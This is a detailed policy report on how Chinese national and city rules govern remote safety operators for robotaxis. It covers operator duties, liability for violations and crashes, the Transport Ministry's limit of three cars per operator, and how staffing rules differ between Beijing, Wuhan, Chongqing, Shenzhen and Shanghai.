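
Under the draft, an operator begins with a health check that includes an alcohol test. The draft refers to the national standard on alcohol limits for drivers, so it treats remote operators much like drivers. The operator then checks that the remote cockpit is complete, that its hardware and software work, and that the cockpit, the company's operations platform and the car are properly connected to the network. The operator reports any fault to the platform.

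The check on the car is lighter. The car tests its own tire pressure, battery, event recorder and other equipment and displays any fault. The operator checks the instrument readings and video for problems and asks for another car if there are any. This arrangement is sensible because the operator can't inspect the car in person, but it makes the operator's check only as reliable as the car's self-diagnosis.

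During normal operation, the operator watches the car and the changes around it. An operator who feels unwell has to report it so that someone else can take over. When a car passes from one operator to another, the new operator repeats the vehicle check. This is quick for three cars, but an operator taking over twenty must either spend much longer on the handover or check each car only briefly.

Crashes are handled separately from other abnormal events, which have graded responses. The operator stops the car in the least risky way, reports to the platform, and then follows steps that depend on whether the crash damaged property, injured someone or killed someone. Ground support staff and the traffic police deal with the scene, and the operator assists them from the office.

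At the end of the shift, the operator checks the cockpit, network and cars again, reports the result and may leave only once the platform has confirmed it. An operator who has to leave early needs the same confirmation. This rule matters more than it would for a taxi driver, because a robotaxi would keep driving with nobody watching it. The operator must also log problems and incidents.

The drafters planned a month of public consultation from late January 2025, an expert review in April and publication in May. It is unclear whether the China Communications and Transportation Association, which sponsored the project, ever issued a final version. The draft applied only to the demonstration application stage. The drafters hoped it would lead to a single national training and examination system, to be worked out with the labor ministry and other departments.

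### What the work is like

Accounts from people who do the job remotely are rare. The fullest comes from Yu, who works in remote assistance at Pony.ai and was interviewed for KrASIA's undated article *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. She described an incident in which emergency systems pulled a number of cars over to the side of the road. Yu had to check that each car had stopped safely and call any passengers still inside. This went on for several hours, and she called it "tense and incredibly busy".

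Yu's account fits what Pony.ai's technology chief told investors about cars that pull over by themselves, and it is a real example of many cars needing attention at once. The cars had already stopped, so a passenger waiting for her call was probably in less danger than one in a car that needed a remote driver. But the wait depended on how many cars she had to handle.

Yu's work also differed from the draft operating standard, which assigns calming passengers to customer service staff. At Pony.ai, at least during that incident, the same person checked the cars and talked to passengers on the phone. An operator who can see the car knows whether it is safe for the passenger to get out, but has less attention for other cars while reassuring that passenger.

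Baidu's operators have also dealt with passengers directly. When reporters from the news agency AFP took a ride in Wuhan in August 2024, a remote employee used the car's touchscreen to remind them to fasten their seatbelts, according to The Jakarta Post's *China's growing robotaxi fleet sparks concern, wonder on streets* (2024). The operator was evidently watching the cabin as well as the road, or was responding to an alert from the car.

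### Who answers for a violation or a crash

AFP reported that "ultimate responsibility for safety" in Wuhan lay with the people monitoring the rides. This fairly describes their job, but it does not settle who pays a fine or compensates an injured cyclist. Police fine an ordinary driver who runs a red light and put penalty points on the driver's license, but if a robotaxi runs one, the responsible party could be the remote operator, the company that runs the service, the car's owner or the manufacturer.

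Beijing's regulation on autonomous vehicles, in force since 1 April 2025, gives duties to individuals, but its own penalties apply to companies. The duties apply to "safety operators" and to "platform safety monitors", the term that best matches remote staff. They must monitor the cars, know the traffic around them, and issue warnings or take over control when necessary. After a crash, the person on duty must take the necessary safety measures and promptly report to the traffic police, although the parties may settle minor damage themselves if they agree on what happened.

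The regulation sets no fine for an operator who fails in these duties. A company that does not provide qualified operators and monitors, or does not manage them properly, is first ordered to correct the problem. If it refuses, it is fined 10,000 to 30,000 yuan. The maximum is about half a year's pay for one operator on Li's numbers. The fine alone would therefore hardly deter a company from understaffing, but the threat of losing its permit is a stronger incentive.

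Operators are not immune, however, because the Beijing regulation leaves in place any liability under other laws. It also refers the police back to national rules for violations and crashes. Those rules were written when every car had a driver, so the regulation does not settle whom the police should treat as the driver of an empty car.

Shenzhen's own regulation, in force since August 2022, is clearer about who is responsible. When a fully automated car with no driver breaks a traffic rule or is at fault in a crash, the car's owner or manager is responsible, and can then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the problem. But "fully automated" means level 5 in the Chinese classification, while the robotaxis on Shenzhen's streets are level 4, for which the regulation calls for a driver.

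A draft revision of the national Road Traffic Safety Law went to the legislature in August 2026 with a new chapter on automated cars. Xiao Yisi reported in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai, that the draft would hold the company that made or imported the car responsible for violations committed while the automated function was active. In most cases, the remote operator would therefore not be held responsible. When another firm counts as the manufacturer, responsibility would also shift from the robotaxi company to that firm, though the two would probably settle by contract who ultimately pays.

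Because the rule applies "while the function is active", it would affect Baidu and Pony.ai differently. If Pony.ai's remote staff only give guidance, the automated function keeps driving, and the manufacturer is responsible for the violation even when the guidance was bad. When a Baidu operator drives the car remotely, the car is in what Baidu has called the non-autonomous driving mode. The rule as reported would then not apply, and the police could well treat the operator as the driver. Remote driving would therefore expose employees to a legal risk that remote assistance mostly avoids.

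Zhou Wei, who directs a research center at the transport ministry's highway institute, proposed a different arrangement two months before the draft for cars with a remote operator and nobody on board. The operator would be the "responsible person" and the transport company the "responsible entity", as Huang Lin reported in *司机开着智驾睡觉，成了网约车乘客最大的安全隐患* (2026). Zhou seems to mean something like the existing system for commercial transport, in which the company is liable but a named, qualified person is in charge of each vehicle.

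Naming an individual has some merit, because an operator with a license to lose has a reason to stay alert, and investigators know whom to ask. But the argument weakens with every car the operator oversees. Suppose an operator is guiding one car around a fallen tree when another of their cars runs a red light across town. The operator did not cause the violation, probably did not see it, and could not have prevented it. Holding them responsible would punish them for the company's staffing decision. Personal responsibility is easier to defend when the operator was driving, or ignored a request for help that they had time to answer.

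No remote safety operator in China is publicly known to have been held responsible for a violation or a crash, so these distinctions remain untested. A case would depend on who controlled the car in the seconds before the event and what the operator could see. In Beijing, companies must give the police evidence after a crash and, on request, data on how it happened or an analysis of it. The robotaxi company therefore supplies much of the evidence on whether its software, its employee or its staffing was at fault.

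## What the national 1:3 guideline says and how far it binds

The national limit of three cars per operator comes from one sentence in the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*. The ministry dated the guidelines 21 November 2023 and announced them on 5 December. They cover automated buses, coaches, taxis and trucks on public roads.

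The staffing clause requires a driver or an in-vehicle safety operator on every bus and coach. Trucks must carry an in-vehicle operator "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions. A conditionally or highly automated taxi must have one in-vehicle safety operator. A fully automated taxi may use remote safety operators instead, with at least one operator for every three cars ("no less than 1:3").

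### Why "no less than 1:3" means at most three cars

The phrase sets a minimum number of people, though it can be misread as a minimum number of cars. In the Chinese original, which the China Academy of Transportation Sciences quotes in its notes to the draft operating standard, the "person-to-vehicle ratio" may not fall below 1:3. One operator for two cars (0.5) is therefore allowed, one for three (0.33) is the minimum, and one for four (0.25) is too low. A company with 100 cars in service needs at least 34 remote operators on duty.

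China Daily's *Guideline unveiled to make public use of autonomous driving vehicles safer* (2023) also interprets the guideline to mean that one person should not oversee more than three cars at a time. The newspaper added the words "at a time". The ministry's text sets a ratio between operators and cars without specifying that each operator must stay within it. If a company has ten operators on shift for 30 cars and two are at lunch, the other eight are watching an average of 3.75 cars each, but the company could still claim to meet the ratio. China Daily's version would rule this out and makes more sense as a safety rule. The ministry's text also doesn't specify whether parked cars count.

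### The conditions for using remote operators

The clause allows remote operators only if safety is assured, the city government consents and the cars stay in designated areas. Consent must come from the government of a "city divided into districts", a legal term for China's larger cities, so a single district's approval is not enough.

The clause does not define assured safety by a crash rate or a test score. Elsewhere, the guidelines describe how a company, before starting service, writes a safety plan that covers staffing, operating conditions, known risks and emergency measures. The company then organizes a professional review and a risk assessment, and submits the plan and the assessment to the local transport, traffic police and emergency management departments. Since the company organizes its own review, the rigor of the process depends largely on how closely the city examines the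 results.

Safety operators must also know the routes, retrain when the automated system changes, and be able to take control of the car in critical situations. This wording does not distinguish between remote and in-vehicle operators. If the requirement to be able to take control covers both, Pony.ai's remote assistants, who only give guidance, would seem not to meet it.

### What changed from the 2022 draft

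The ministry had published a draft for comment on 8 August 2022 (Morrison Foerster, *MOT Circulates Consultation Draft of Self-Driving Vehicle Safety Guidance*, 2022). *Nation releases first draft of rules on self-driving vehicles in public* (Fan, 2022) described it as China's first national draft guideline on self-driving public transport. The draft did not include an operator-to-vehicle ratio.

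| | August 2022 draft | November 2023 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 and 4 taxis | A driver | One in-vehicle safety operator |
| Level 5 taxis | A "remote driver or safety officer" | Remote safety operators allowed, with conditions |
| Level 5 buses and trucks | Same rule as for taxis | A person on board (for trucks, "in principle") |
| Cars per remote operator | No limit | At most three |
| City government's consent to remote operators | No such condition | A condition |
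| Data saved around an incident | At least 90 seconds before and 30 after | At least 90 seconds before |
| Places and weather | Routes away from schools, hospitals and large shops; service stops in severe weather | No such rule |

The ministry tightened the draft's rules on remote operators but dropped some restrictions on where and when the cars could run. It also removed a list of failures that a company would have had to correct before resuming service, including running cars without the required drivers, failing to monitor them, and supplying false data. Under the final text, transport departments order companies to fix "major safety hazards", so an official who finds one operator watching five cars must first decide whether that is a major hazard.

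### A rule for level 5 taxis and a fleet of level 4 cars

Read literally, the staffing clause does not allow any of today's robotaxis to run without staff on board. It requires a staff member in every level 4 taxi and reserves remote operators for fully automated taxis, which under the guidelines' definitions means level 5. Baidu classifies its cars as level 4, S&P Global (2025) describes Pony.ai's service as "fully driverless Level 4", and WeRide places its own products at levels 2 to 4. Apollo Go was nevertheless carrying passengers without staff on board before the ministry issued the guidelines, and it continued afterwards.

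The most likely explanation is that the guidelines do not cover these cars. They apply to vehicles with product approval from the industry authorities and require ordinary registration and license plates. Test and demonstration cars belong to a separate system. A consultation draft of the 2021 national test rules admitted only cars that had never been registered, and these ran on temporary plates. Shantou's city rules contain the same condition. Product approval for automated cars has also been rare. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in August 2026 that two level 3 models had received conditional approval in 2025, and did not mention any level 4 model.

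The national test rules do not fully explain why the driver's seat can be empty either. The 2021 consultation draft called for a driver to monitor the car from inside it, and it barred test and demonstration cars from commercial transport. Shantou's rules also describe a driver who acts from inside the car. But the consultation draft let provinces and cities write their own implementing rules, and cities went further. Shanghai's rules, in force since February 2022, cover level 3 and level 4 cars from road testing through to commercial operation. The Xiamen industry bureau's (厦门市工信局) draft *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026) still cites the 2021 national rules as the basis for a "demonstration operation" stage.

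Under the procedure in the 2021 consultation draft, a company applies to the city, which issues a notice naming the car, the driver, the roads and the period. The police then issue temporary plates based on that notice. If the city accepts a remote safety operator in place of the driver in the car, the car can run empty without the city having to classify it as level 5. This last point is an interpretation of how the city permits fit with the national texts, and the ministry is not known to have confirmed it.

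If this explanation is right and demonstration cars fall outside the guidelines, the 1:3 limit does not directly bind them either. A company can hardly claim that the guidelines authorize its remote operators while ignoring the sentence that restricts such operators to level 5 taxis. For cars on demonstration permits, 1:3 would be a benchmark that becomes binding only if a city adopts it in its own rules or permits.

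Some evidence suggests that the two systems are not completely separate. The guidelines require automated transport vehicles to follow the 2021 test rules, among others. The China Academy of Transportation Sciences, which belongs to the ministry, also quotes the staffing clause in its notes to a standard written for the demonstration stage. Its researchers evidently thought the clause was relevant there, though they may have used it only as a benchmark.

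The ministry may instead have used "fully automated" loosely, to mean a taxi with nobody inside. The restriction to designated areas fits this reading, because a level 5 car could by definition drive anywhere. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, also describes the exception as one for "driverless taxis". But the sentence before the exception requires highly automated taxis to have a person on board, so the loose reading would mean that the ministry ignored its own definitions within a single clause.

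The ministry may also have meant the guideline literally, and intended remote operators for a kind of car that did not yet exist. Both explanations could be true, since the ministry could have set a strict rule for ordinary commercial service while letting cities experiment under test permits.

A separate national program was stricter. On 17 November 2023, four ministries, including transport, launched a pilot in which selected level 3 and level 4 models could gain product approval and then ordinary registration. The pilot's implementation guide requires a safety operator in the driver's seat. Remote staff watch the car and prompt the operator to intervene. A robotaxi company therefore has little reason to move a driverless service from the test system to this pilot, because it would have to put someone back behind the wheel.

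### The legal force of a trial guideline

The ministry's General Office issued the document as a trial guideline, which ranks below a law, a State Council regulation or a formal ministerial rule. Morrison Foerster called the 2022 version "draft industry guidance". The text mostly uses mandatory language, but a document of this rank cannot create fines, and this one sets no specific penalty for exceeding three cars per operator. If a company cannot guarantee safety, the authorities have to act under existing laws, such as those on workplace safety and road traffic.

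Local officials nevertheless have considerable power over a company that wants to run an ordinary commercial service. The company needs a business license, a transport certificate for each car from the local transport department, and the city government's consent to use remote operators. A city can make 1:3 a condition of its consent, and a company that then gives each operator four cars risks losing its permission to operate.

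Local transport departments may set stricter requirements than the guidelines do, so a city could require a ratio of 1:2 or 1:1. The guidelines contain no provision for looser requirements, such as a waiver for companies with good safety records or a procedure for raising the limit as the technology improves. The natural reading is that no city may approve a ratio looser than 1:3 for a service that the guidelines cover.

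A city could still defend a looser ratio by arguing that its robotaxis run on test or demonstration permits and so fall outside the guideline. A city whose legislature has passed its own regulation on automated cars has a second argument, because that regulation is local law and the guideline is not. Neither argument is known to have been tested in court. The ministry can also pressure a city without suing it, and it should know what cities are doing, since provincial transport departments must report to it on automated transport services by the end of each year.

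### Data that authorities can check

Officials can't see from the street how many cars a remote operator is watching, so they need records. The guidelines require each car to send "key" information about its status to the company and the local authorities in real time. The car must also save data from at least the 90 seconds before any accident or failure of its automated system.

The record must contain at least ten items:

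- the car's identity
- its control mode
- its location
- its speed, acceleration and direction
- what it detected around it and how it responded
- the state of its lights and signals
- video of its surroundings in every direction
- video and sound from inside
- any remote control commands it received
- any faults

The control mode and the remote commands are the most useful items for judging an operator's part in a crash. If an Apollo Go car hits a barrier during remote driving, investigators can compare when the brake command arrived with when the barrier appeared on video. It is less clear what a Pony.ai car must record, because a suggested path may not count as a "remote control command".

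The car can record only the commands that reach it. If an operator brakes and the network loses the command, the evidence is on the company's servers. The ten items also omit which operator was responsible for the car, how many other cars that person had, and how long a request for help went unanswered. Officials could use the data to reconstruct a single intervention, but to check compliance with 1:3 they would also need staff rosters and logs of which cars were assigned to each operator. The 2022 draft required 30 seconds of data after an incident, which would have shown whether an operator responded quickly.

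These data duties probably apply to the robotaxis even if the staffing clause does not. The consultation draft of the 2021 test rules requires the same ten data items and the same 90-second record. It also requires cars to send the first four items in real time and companies to keep the data for at least a year. Shantou requires the same items and storage period, and extends the record to 90 seconds after an incident.

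The November 2023 pilot has a tougher rule on handing over evidence, which applies only to vehicles in the pilot. Within two hours of an accident, companies must upload video that normally covers at least the 15 seconds before it and the five seconds after. A company that fails to supply the required information on time without good reason bears responsibility for the accident.

### Why three, and whether the limit has changed

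The guidelines give no reason for the limit of three vehicles per remote operator, and the China Academy of Transportation Sciences repeats it in its notes without justifying it. The ministry may have borrowed the number from cities that were already experimenting with remote operators, but no known published explanation confirms this.

The chance of two cars needing help at once rises gradually as an operator takes on more cars, so it gives no obvious reason to stop at three. If each car needs help 1 percent of the time, a fourth car raises that chance from about 0.03 percent to 0.06 percent. The ministry has not supported the limit with published data on how often cars need help, how long each intervention takes or how often several cars get into trouble together.

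No revision or replacement of the guidelines is publicly known as of December 2026. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology had found no final version when it published its translation in October 2025, almost two years after the trial version came out. The China Academy of Transportation Sciences said in January 2025 that a national standard for automated vehicle operating services was being drafted. That standard might eventually cover staffing. The mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, which Xinhua reported in August 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It regulates the vehicles and their manufacturers and does not replace the staffing clause.

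## How Beijing, Wuhan and other cities moved from one operator per car to several

China's national test rules of April 2018 required a safety driver on board who was ready to take over if the system failed, and Pan notes that most Chinese cities had required one too. Each driver could look after only one car, so the rules didn't need to specify a 1:1 ratio of operators to cars.

According to the law firm JunHe, Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing and other cities began issuing their own rules in December 2017, before the national rules of 12 April 2018. Cities also acted first on remote operators. Beijing allowed them in tests in 2020, Wuhan and Chongqing allowed paid rides in cars with no staff on board in 2022, and the national guideline of three cars per operator came at the end of 2023.

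### Beijing's 1:1 rule of 2020

In November 2020, Beijing revised its trial rules for road tests of autonomous vehicles, adding a category called "driverless testing" in which the test driver could sit in the driver's seat, in another seat or at a remote seat outside the car.

Under the staffing rule, a company must provide at least one test driver for each car, and one test driver may not monitor several cars at the same time. Without the ban on monitoring several cars, a company could try to meet the staffing minimum by naming the same person for every car.

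To qualify, a company's cars also had to complete more than 30,000 km of automated road testing with no serious rule violation, at-fault crash or loss of control, and pass a driverless test on a closed site. The first application could cover at most five cars. After more than 40,000 km of driverless testing without an at-fault crash or loss of control, the company could apply for more, and a joint group of the city's transport, police and industry departments decided how many the roads could take. The rules confined the cars to designated roads or areas but did not set an area in square kilometers.

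A company with five cars could cover 40,000 km in 40 days if each car drove 200 km a day. It could therefore expand fairly quickly, but every extra car needed its own operator.

Baidu's Beijing licenses of December 2020 were for five cars with five remote drivers, which fits these rules. A first application could cover at most five cars, and monitoring five cars required at least five remote drivers.

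Remote operators needed at least 50 hours of practice controlling a car remotely, on top of 50 hours in a test car, including ten hours of taking over in dangerous situations. They also had to rest for at least half an hour every two hours, which the later competency standards for the job don't require. With these breaks, a car's operator is available for only two hours in every two and a half, so a company needs 1.25 people on shift for each car that runs without stopping.

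Officials could check compliance with the ratio by looking at signed test plans. Before each test, the company had to assign one driver to each car, and that driver signed a test plan, which the company kept for at least three years. The person who signed also counted as the driver if the car broke a traffic law or crashed. The 2023 national guidelines do not require such a record.

If a company broke the rules, the joint group could withdraw approval for all of its test cars and refuse new applications for a year. That would hurt a robotaxi company far more than the fine of up to 30,000 yuan in Beijing's 2025 regulation.

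The 2020 rules were less clear about passenger tests. They always required a test driver but did not specify whether that driver could be remote with passengers on board. Passenger tests were a separate category with three stages, which required 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 km of automated driving in the stage before. Members of the public could ride from the second stage, but the company could not run the cars as a transport business.

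### Out of the driver's seat, then out of the car

In April 2021 Beijing set up a "policy pilot zone" for automated cars. The city's plan covered 225 square kilometers of Yizhuang, a new town in the southeast also known as Beijing E-Town, along with Daxing airport and about 143 km of highways. It allowed the zone to set the number of test cars according to what local traffic could handle and to write its own test rules, which now mattered more for robotaxis in Yizhuang than the city's rules. The plan also supported fare-charging services and called for tolerance of failures in new technology.

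In October 2021 the zone's driverless tests began to follow a fixed order. The operator would move from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally out of the car to a remote post, Cao Zheng reported in *Beijing Daily* in March 2023. Each move left the operator less able to take the controls and let officials see how the cars performed before the next one.

This was stricter in one respect than the 2020 rules, which let a qualified company choose any of the three positions. Baidu had held licenses for tests with remote drivers since December 2020, but it still had to go through the passenger-seat and back-seat stages before it received a remote-stage permit in the zone two years later.

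While the operator was in the car, each car needed its own operator, but the zone relaxed other conditions. In November 2021 it allowed up to 100 cars with a person in the driver's seat to charge fares within 60 square kilometers. In July 2022 it added 30 fare-charging cars with an empty driver's seat. By January 2023, 70 "unmanned" passenger cars had covered more than 1.3 million kilometers in the zone, according to China Daily's *Beijing's first batch of self-driving passenger cars performs road tests* (2023). An employee must have been in another seat for most of that distance, because tests with nobody on board had only just begun.

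Permits for those tests came on 30 December 2022. They allowed Baidu and Pony.ai to run a total of 20 cars, in groups, within 20 square kilometers and at set hours. Pony.ai had ten of the cars, which leaves ten for Baidu. For the first time in the zone, one operator could in principle watch several cars, but neither newspaper gives the ratio. If the zone kept the city's 2020 rule, the 20 cars needed 20 remote operators, but the zone could set a different number. The mileage the zone required for this stage is not established either.

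In March 2023 Pony.ai and others received permits to carry passengers in cars with no staff on board, in a 60-square-kilometer area of the zone. The rides were free. The app assigned cars at random from a fleet that still included some with staff, so passengers could not choose one without. Pony.ai told *Beijing Daily* that its ten cars had gone three months without an accident, but this is a small sample, and the company did not report how often remote staff had helped the cars.

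### Beijing's regulation without a ratio

Beijing's regulation on autonomous vehicles, in force since 1 April 2025, gave the city's system a stronger legal basis. After road testing and demonstration application, a company can request a safety assessment and then apply for a "road application pilot", a stage with its own license. A company that starts a pilot without permission loses the income from it and may be fined 30,000 to 100,000 yuan.

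The regulation sets no operator-to-vehicle ratio, fleet limit, service area or mileage threshold. Companies in the pilot stage must provide safety operators and platform safety monitors "as prescribed", and the city's transport department writes the detailed rules on vehicles and staff. The transport department, the industry department and the traffic police jointly decide the total number of cars for each use, based on road capacity. The city government approves the areas where the cars may run.

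There is good reason to leave a ratio out of a law. A limit that suits the cars of 2025 may be wrong for those of 2027, and the transport department can change its own rules much faster than a city legislature can change a law. But the public can find a number in a regulation, such as the 1:1 rule of 2020, more easily than one in a permit. It is unclear whether Beijing now sets a ratio for its pilot services.

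The regulation also leaves a gap in the rules for breakdowns. When a car develops a fault or leaves its permitted area, the "driver or safety operator" must respond, for example by taking over manually, switching on the hazard lights, slowing down or parking it out of the way. The clause does not mention platform monitors, though another clause requires them to take control when needed. When nobody is on board, a monitor will often be the only person able to do any of this.

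### Wuhan

Wuhan allowed passenger rides with no operator in the car before Beijing did. The August 2022 permits for paid rides of this kind, reported by NBC Bay Area, covered ten cars across Wuhan and Chongqing, or five in each city if they were split evenly. Beijing first allowed such rides seven months later, and only if they were free.

Apollo Go's service area in Wuhan eventually grew to 3,000 square kilometers, fifty times the area that Beijing opened to empty passenger cars in March 2023. This comparison overstates Wuhan's lead, because the figures are from different years and Beijing was expanding too. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* (Yu, Zhu and Zheng) cites projections that automated driving in Beijing would extend to 12 districts and 2,000 square kilometers. The size of Wuhan's fleet is harder to track, but at least 100 cars stopped there on one evening in March 2026,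 so the fleet had grown at least twentyfold from five cars.

A company could charge fares sooner in Wuhan, with no staff in the car, and could expand over a huge area, which is enough to explain the city's reputation for being permissive. None of this concerns the number of cars per operator. Wuhan could have been generous with roads and licenses while requiring one operator per car, or it could have left the ratio to Baidu. The ratio in the 2022 permit and the mileage the city required are not established. Wuhan has had its own regulation on intelligent connected vehicles (the official Chinese term for cars with automated driving and data links) since March 2025, but it is unclear whether that regulation sets a ratio.

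Wuhan may have had few detailed rules on remote work. A center under the city's transport bureau helped the China Academy of Transportation Sciences draft the operating standard for remote safety operators, and the standard's notes described the norms for the job as still unclear in January 2025. That description would be less likely if Wuhan had already had a detailed procedure for the country's best-known driverless service. But the notes were about how operators should work, not how many cars each could watch, and a city can set a ratio without regulating the rest of the job.

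Competition between cities may have played a part. Yu, Zhu and Zheng argue that local lawmaking helps the industry partly through regulatory competition, and list Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Suzhou, Wuxi and Shanghai's Pudong district among the places that made their own laws on automated cars before Beijing did. Baidu and Huawei helped fund their research, so they may be inclined to see such competition as healthy. Competition can also push cities to accept weaker safeguards. Their argument is about legislation in general and is not evidence that any city relaxed its staffing rules to attract a company.

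Driverless kilometers in Wuhan can also make it easier for a company to get a permit in a stricter city. Beijing's 2025 regulation lets officials simplify their review of a company that has carried out similar tests elsewhere, and Chongqing has a similar provision. These provisions shorten the application but do not let a company carry over its operator-to-vehicle ratio from another city.

### Chongqing's rule and the way around it

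Chongqing's city-wide rules are misleading because, on their face, they exclude remote operators altogether, even though Baidu had received a permit for empty cars there less than two months earlier. Four city departments issued the rules, which cover testing and using intelligent connected vehicles, on 30 September 2022. They require an approved driver in the driver's seat and define that driver as someone who sits there during tests and demonstrations. The driver must always monitor the car and act from inside it in an emergency.

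Another article makes an exception for districts with a "policy pilot zone," whose governments run their own tests and report to the city every six months. Baidu's permit was for a suburban area of Chongqing. That area was probably one of these zones, so the empty cars could have been allowed despite the city's rule.

Beijing used the same arrangement in Yizhuang. The city as a whole keeps a cautious rule while one zone tests a looser one. Officials can then confine a failure to that zone and extend whatever works to the rest of the city. However, the published rules may not reflect what happens on the road. Someone who read only Chongqing's city-wide rules in late 2022, for example, would have wrongly concluded that the city had no driverless taxis.

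### Shenzhen and Shanghai

Shenzhen's documented staffing rule is close to Beijing's from 2020. In 2025 the city's transport bureau published a draft revision of its rules on road tests and demonstrations. Under the draft, a company applying to run driverless tests or demonstrations must provide a safety operator for every car in its application, to monitor the car in real time and take over in an emergency. "Driverless" here means only that nobody is in the driver's seat, so the operator may be in another seat.

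The draft resembles Beijing's 2020 rules in several details. A company needs 30,000 km of automated driving before it can begin driverless tests, must check the mobile signal before and during each session, and must be able to tell whether a command came from the driver's seat, another seat or a remote post. Unlike Beijing's rules, the draft does not explicitly ban monitoring several cars at once. It still reads most naturally as requiring one operator per car, but a company might argue that one person serving three cars counts as an operator for each, and the text does not plainly exclude this.

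Shenzhen's draft is much less strict about fleet size. A first application may cover ten passenger cars instead of five. The company can ask for more after 1,000 km of driverless running with no traffic violation and no crash for which its car was mainly responsible. If that distance is a total for the fleet, ten cars would each have to drive 100 km, perhaps a day's driving. Beijing had asked for 40,000 km in 2020. The draft also called for another 10,000 km of driverless testing before a company could move on to driverless demonstrations. It is not established whether Shenzhen adopted the draft.

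Shanghai began with Pudong, a district on the east side of the city. In November 2022 the standing committee of the Shanghai People's Congress adopted the *Provisions of Pudong New Area* (2022), which promote new uses of driverless cars in the district. In February 2023 three city departments issued a technical plan for testing cars with no driver or safety operator. The plan applied to cars that had already been tested with a person on board. Pudong's government published detailed implementing rules that April. It is unclear whether Pudong required a specific ratio of operators to cars.

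A later, undated consultation draft of Shanghai's revised measures on testing and demonstration sets the ratio of remote operators to level 4 cars with nobody on board at 1:1 "in principle". A company may apply to change the ratio based on how its cars actually perform. If the city's working group agrees, the company may assign each operator up to three cars.

This is the clearest known description of how a company could move from one operator per car to several cars per operator. It also adds the national limit of three cars per operator to Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration cars, which the national guideline probably does not cover by itself. Robotaxi companies in Shanghai would then have to follow the limit whatever the guideline means by "fully automated".

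The draft doesn't specify what performance would justify a change. It sets no mileage threshold, maximum crash rate or limit on how often cars may need help. The city would still have much of the data for such a test, because companies must report each time the automated system switches off, requests intervention or starts a maneuver to reach a minimal risk condition. A ratio of 1:3 looks rash if these events happen once every 50 km, but even 1:1 may be more supervision than the cars need if they happen once every 50,000 km. An application based on these figures would be far more convincing than one based on kilometers driven without a crash, since operators may have prevented many crashes and the company wants each operator to supervise more cars.

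The draft would also affect how operators work:

- Cars with nobody on board must support both remote assistance and remote control. Pony.ai, which runs a service in Shanghai, would need cars that can accept remote control even if its staff never use it.
- The company must have a backup control link between the remote center and the car.
- When a car develops a fault, it must begin a minimal-risk maneuver at once, and the remote operator must make sure that it is safe. If it cannot move, ground support staff must go to the scene within two hours, which is a long time for a car stuck in a traffic lane.
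- A company that doesn't provide the required operators must correct the problem. If it refuses, the working group suspends its tests or service.

Wuxi, in Jiangsu province, has separate regulatory tracks for cars with and without a driver, and the driverless track includes remote driving. Companies must go through the stages in order and may run driverless cars only in areas the city designates. No ratio is documented for Wuxi or for Guangzhou, where Pony.ai and WeRide both have large services.

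### Did cities loosen their limits as fleets grew?

Chinese cities clearly relaxed the conditions on where driverless cars could run, how many a company could have and whether it could charge passengers. But there is no documented case of a city raising its written limit on cars per operator, even though cities are often said to have let each operator watch more cars as fleets grew.

To show that a city moved from one operator per car to several, one would need two rules from that city, the later one with a looser ratio. Beijing comes closest. It set a ratio of 1:1 in 2020, and its 2025 regulation gives no number, but the transport department can still impose a limit, so the omission does not show that the ratio was loosened. Shanghai's draft allows a move from 1:1 to 1:3, but it is only a draft, and the ratio in the measures it would replace is not established. Shenzhen's 2025 draft is evidence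 against such a move, since it still asked for one operator per car when the large companies were already expanding.

The timing doesn't fit the claim very well either. The national limit of three cars per operator dates from November 2023 and has not changed since. Apollo Go's worldwide fleet was a little over 1,000 cars in May 2025, and Pony.ai alone had 2,768 by September 2026, so most of the growth came after the limit was set. Hiring one operator per car would have made this growth much more expensive, so the looser ratio may have helped fleets grow, rather than the other way around. Better software could also have caused both.

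In Beijing's zone, the number of cars allowed to run with nobody inside rose from zero to 20 in December 2022, and within three months the area had tripled and the cars were carrying passengers. Officials could have relaxed the operator-to-vehicle ratio in the same way, one company at a time, by changing a condition in a permit. Shanghai's draft would create a formal procedure for such decisions. Most robotaxi permits are unpublished, and news reports about them give the number of cars and the area but seldom the number of operators.

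A practice can also spread without permission. If a company has one operator for twenty cars when its permit sets a limit of three, officials who know and do nothing are tolerating a breach. If the permit allows twenty, the company is following its terms, although the city may be at odds with the national guideline. If the permit sets no ratio, there may be no breach. A ratio reported on an investor call could fit any of these cases, so it cannot by itself show that a city changed its rules. No Chinese city is known to have officially admitted tolerating a ratio above its own limit.

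No published city rule is known to allow more than three cars per remote operator. Shanghai's draft is the loosest known, and it allows no more than the national limit. A looser rule may exist, most plausibly among the detailed rules of Beijing's pilot zone or in Wuhan, where the staffing terms are not established.

In the table, "not established" means that the ratio is undocumented, and a city may well have set one.

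| City | Date | Instrument | Operator-to-vehicle ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | April 2018 | Test rules | 1:1 in effect, with the driver on board | Written rule, replaced in 2021 |
| Beijing | November 2020 | Trial rules for road tests | 1:1, with a ban on monitoring several cars | Written rule; whether it still applies is not established |
| Beijing (pilot zone) | October 2021 | Three-stage plan | 1:1 in effect while the operator is in the car; remote stage not established | Zone policy |
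| Beijing (pilot zone) | December 2022 | Remote-stage test permits for 20 cars | Not established | Permit |
| Beijing (pilot zone) | March 2023 | Permits for free passenger rides | Not established | Permit |
| Beijing | April 2025 | Regulation on autonomous vehicles | None; staff "as prescribed" | Written rule, in force |
| Wuhan | August 2022 | Permit for paid rides with nobody on board | Not established | Permit |
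| Wuhan | March 2025 | Regulation on intelligent connected vehicles | Not established | Written rule, in force |
| Chongqing | August 2022 | Permit for paid rides with nobody on board | Not established | Permit |
| Chongqing | September 2022 | Rules on testing and use | 1:1 in effect, with the driver in the driver's seat | Written rule; pilot zones run their own tests |
| Shenzhen | 2025 | Draft revision of test and demonstration rules | An operator for every car, probably 1:1 | Draft; adoption not established |
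| Shanghai (Pudong) | November 2022 to April 2023 | Provisions and implementing rules | Not established | Written rules |
| Shanghai | Undated | Draft revision of test and demonstration measures | 1:1 in principle, up to 1:3 with approval | Draft; adoption not established |

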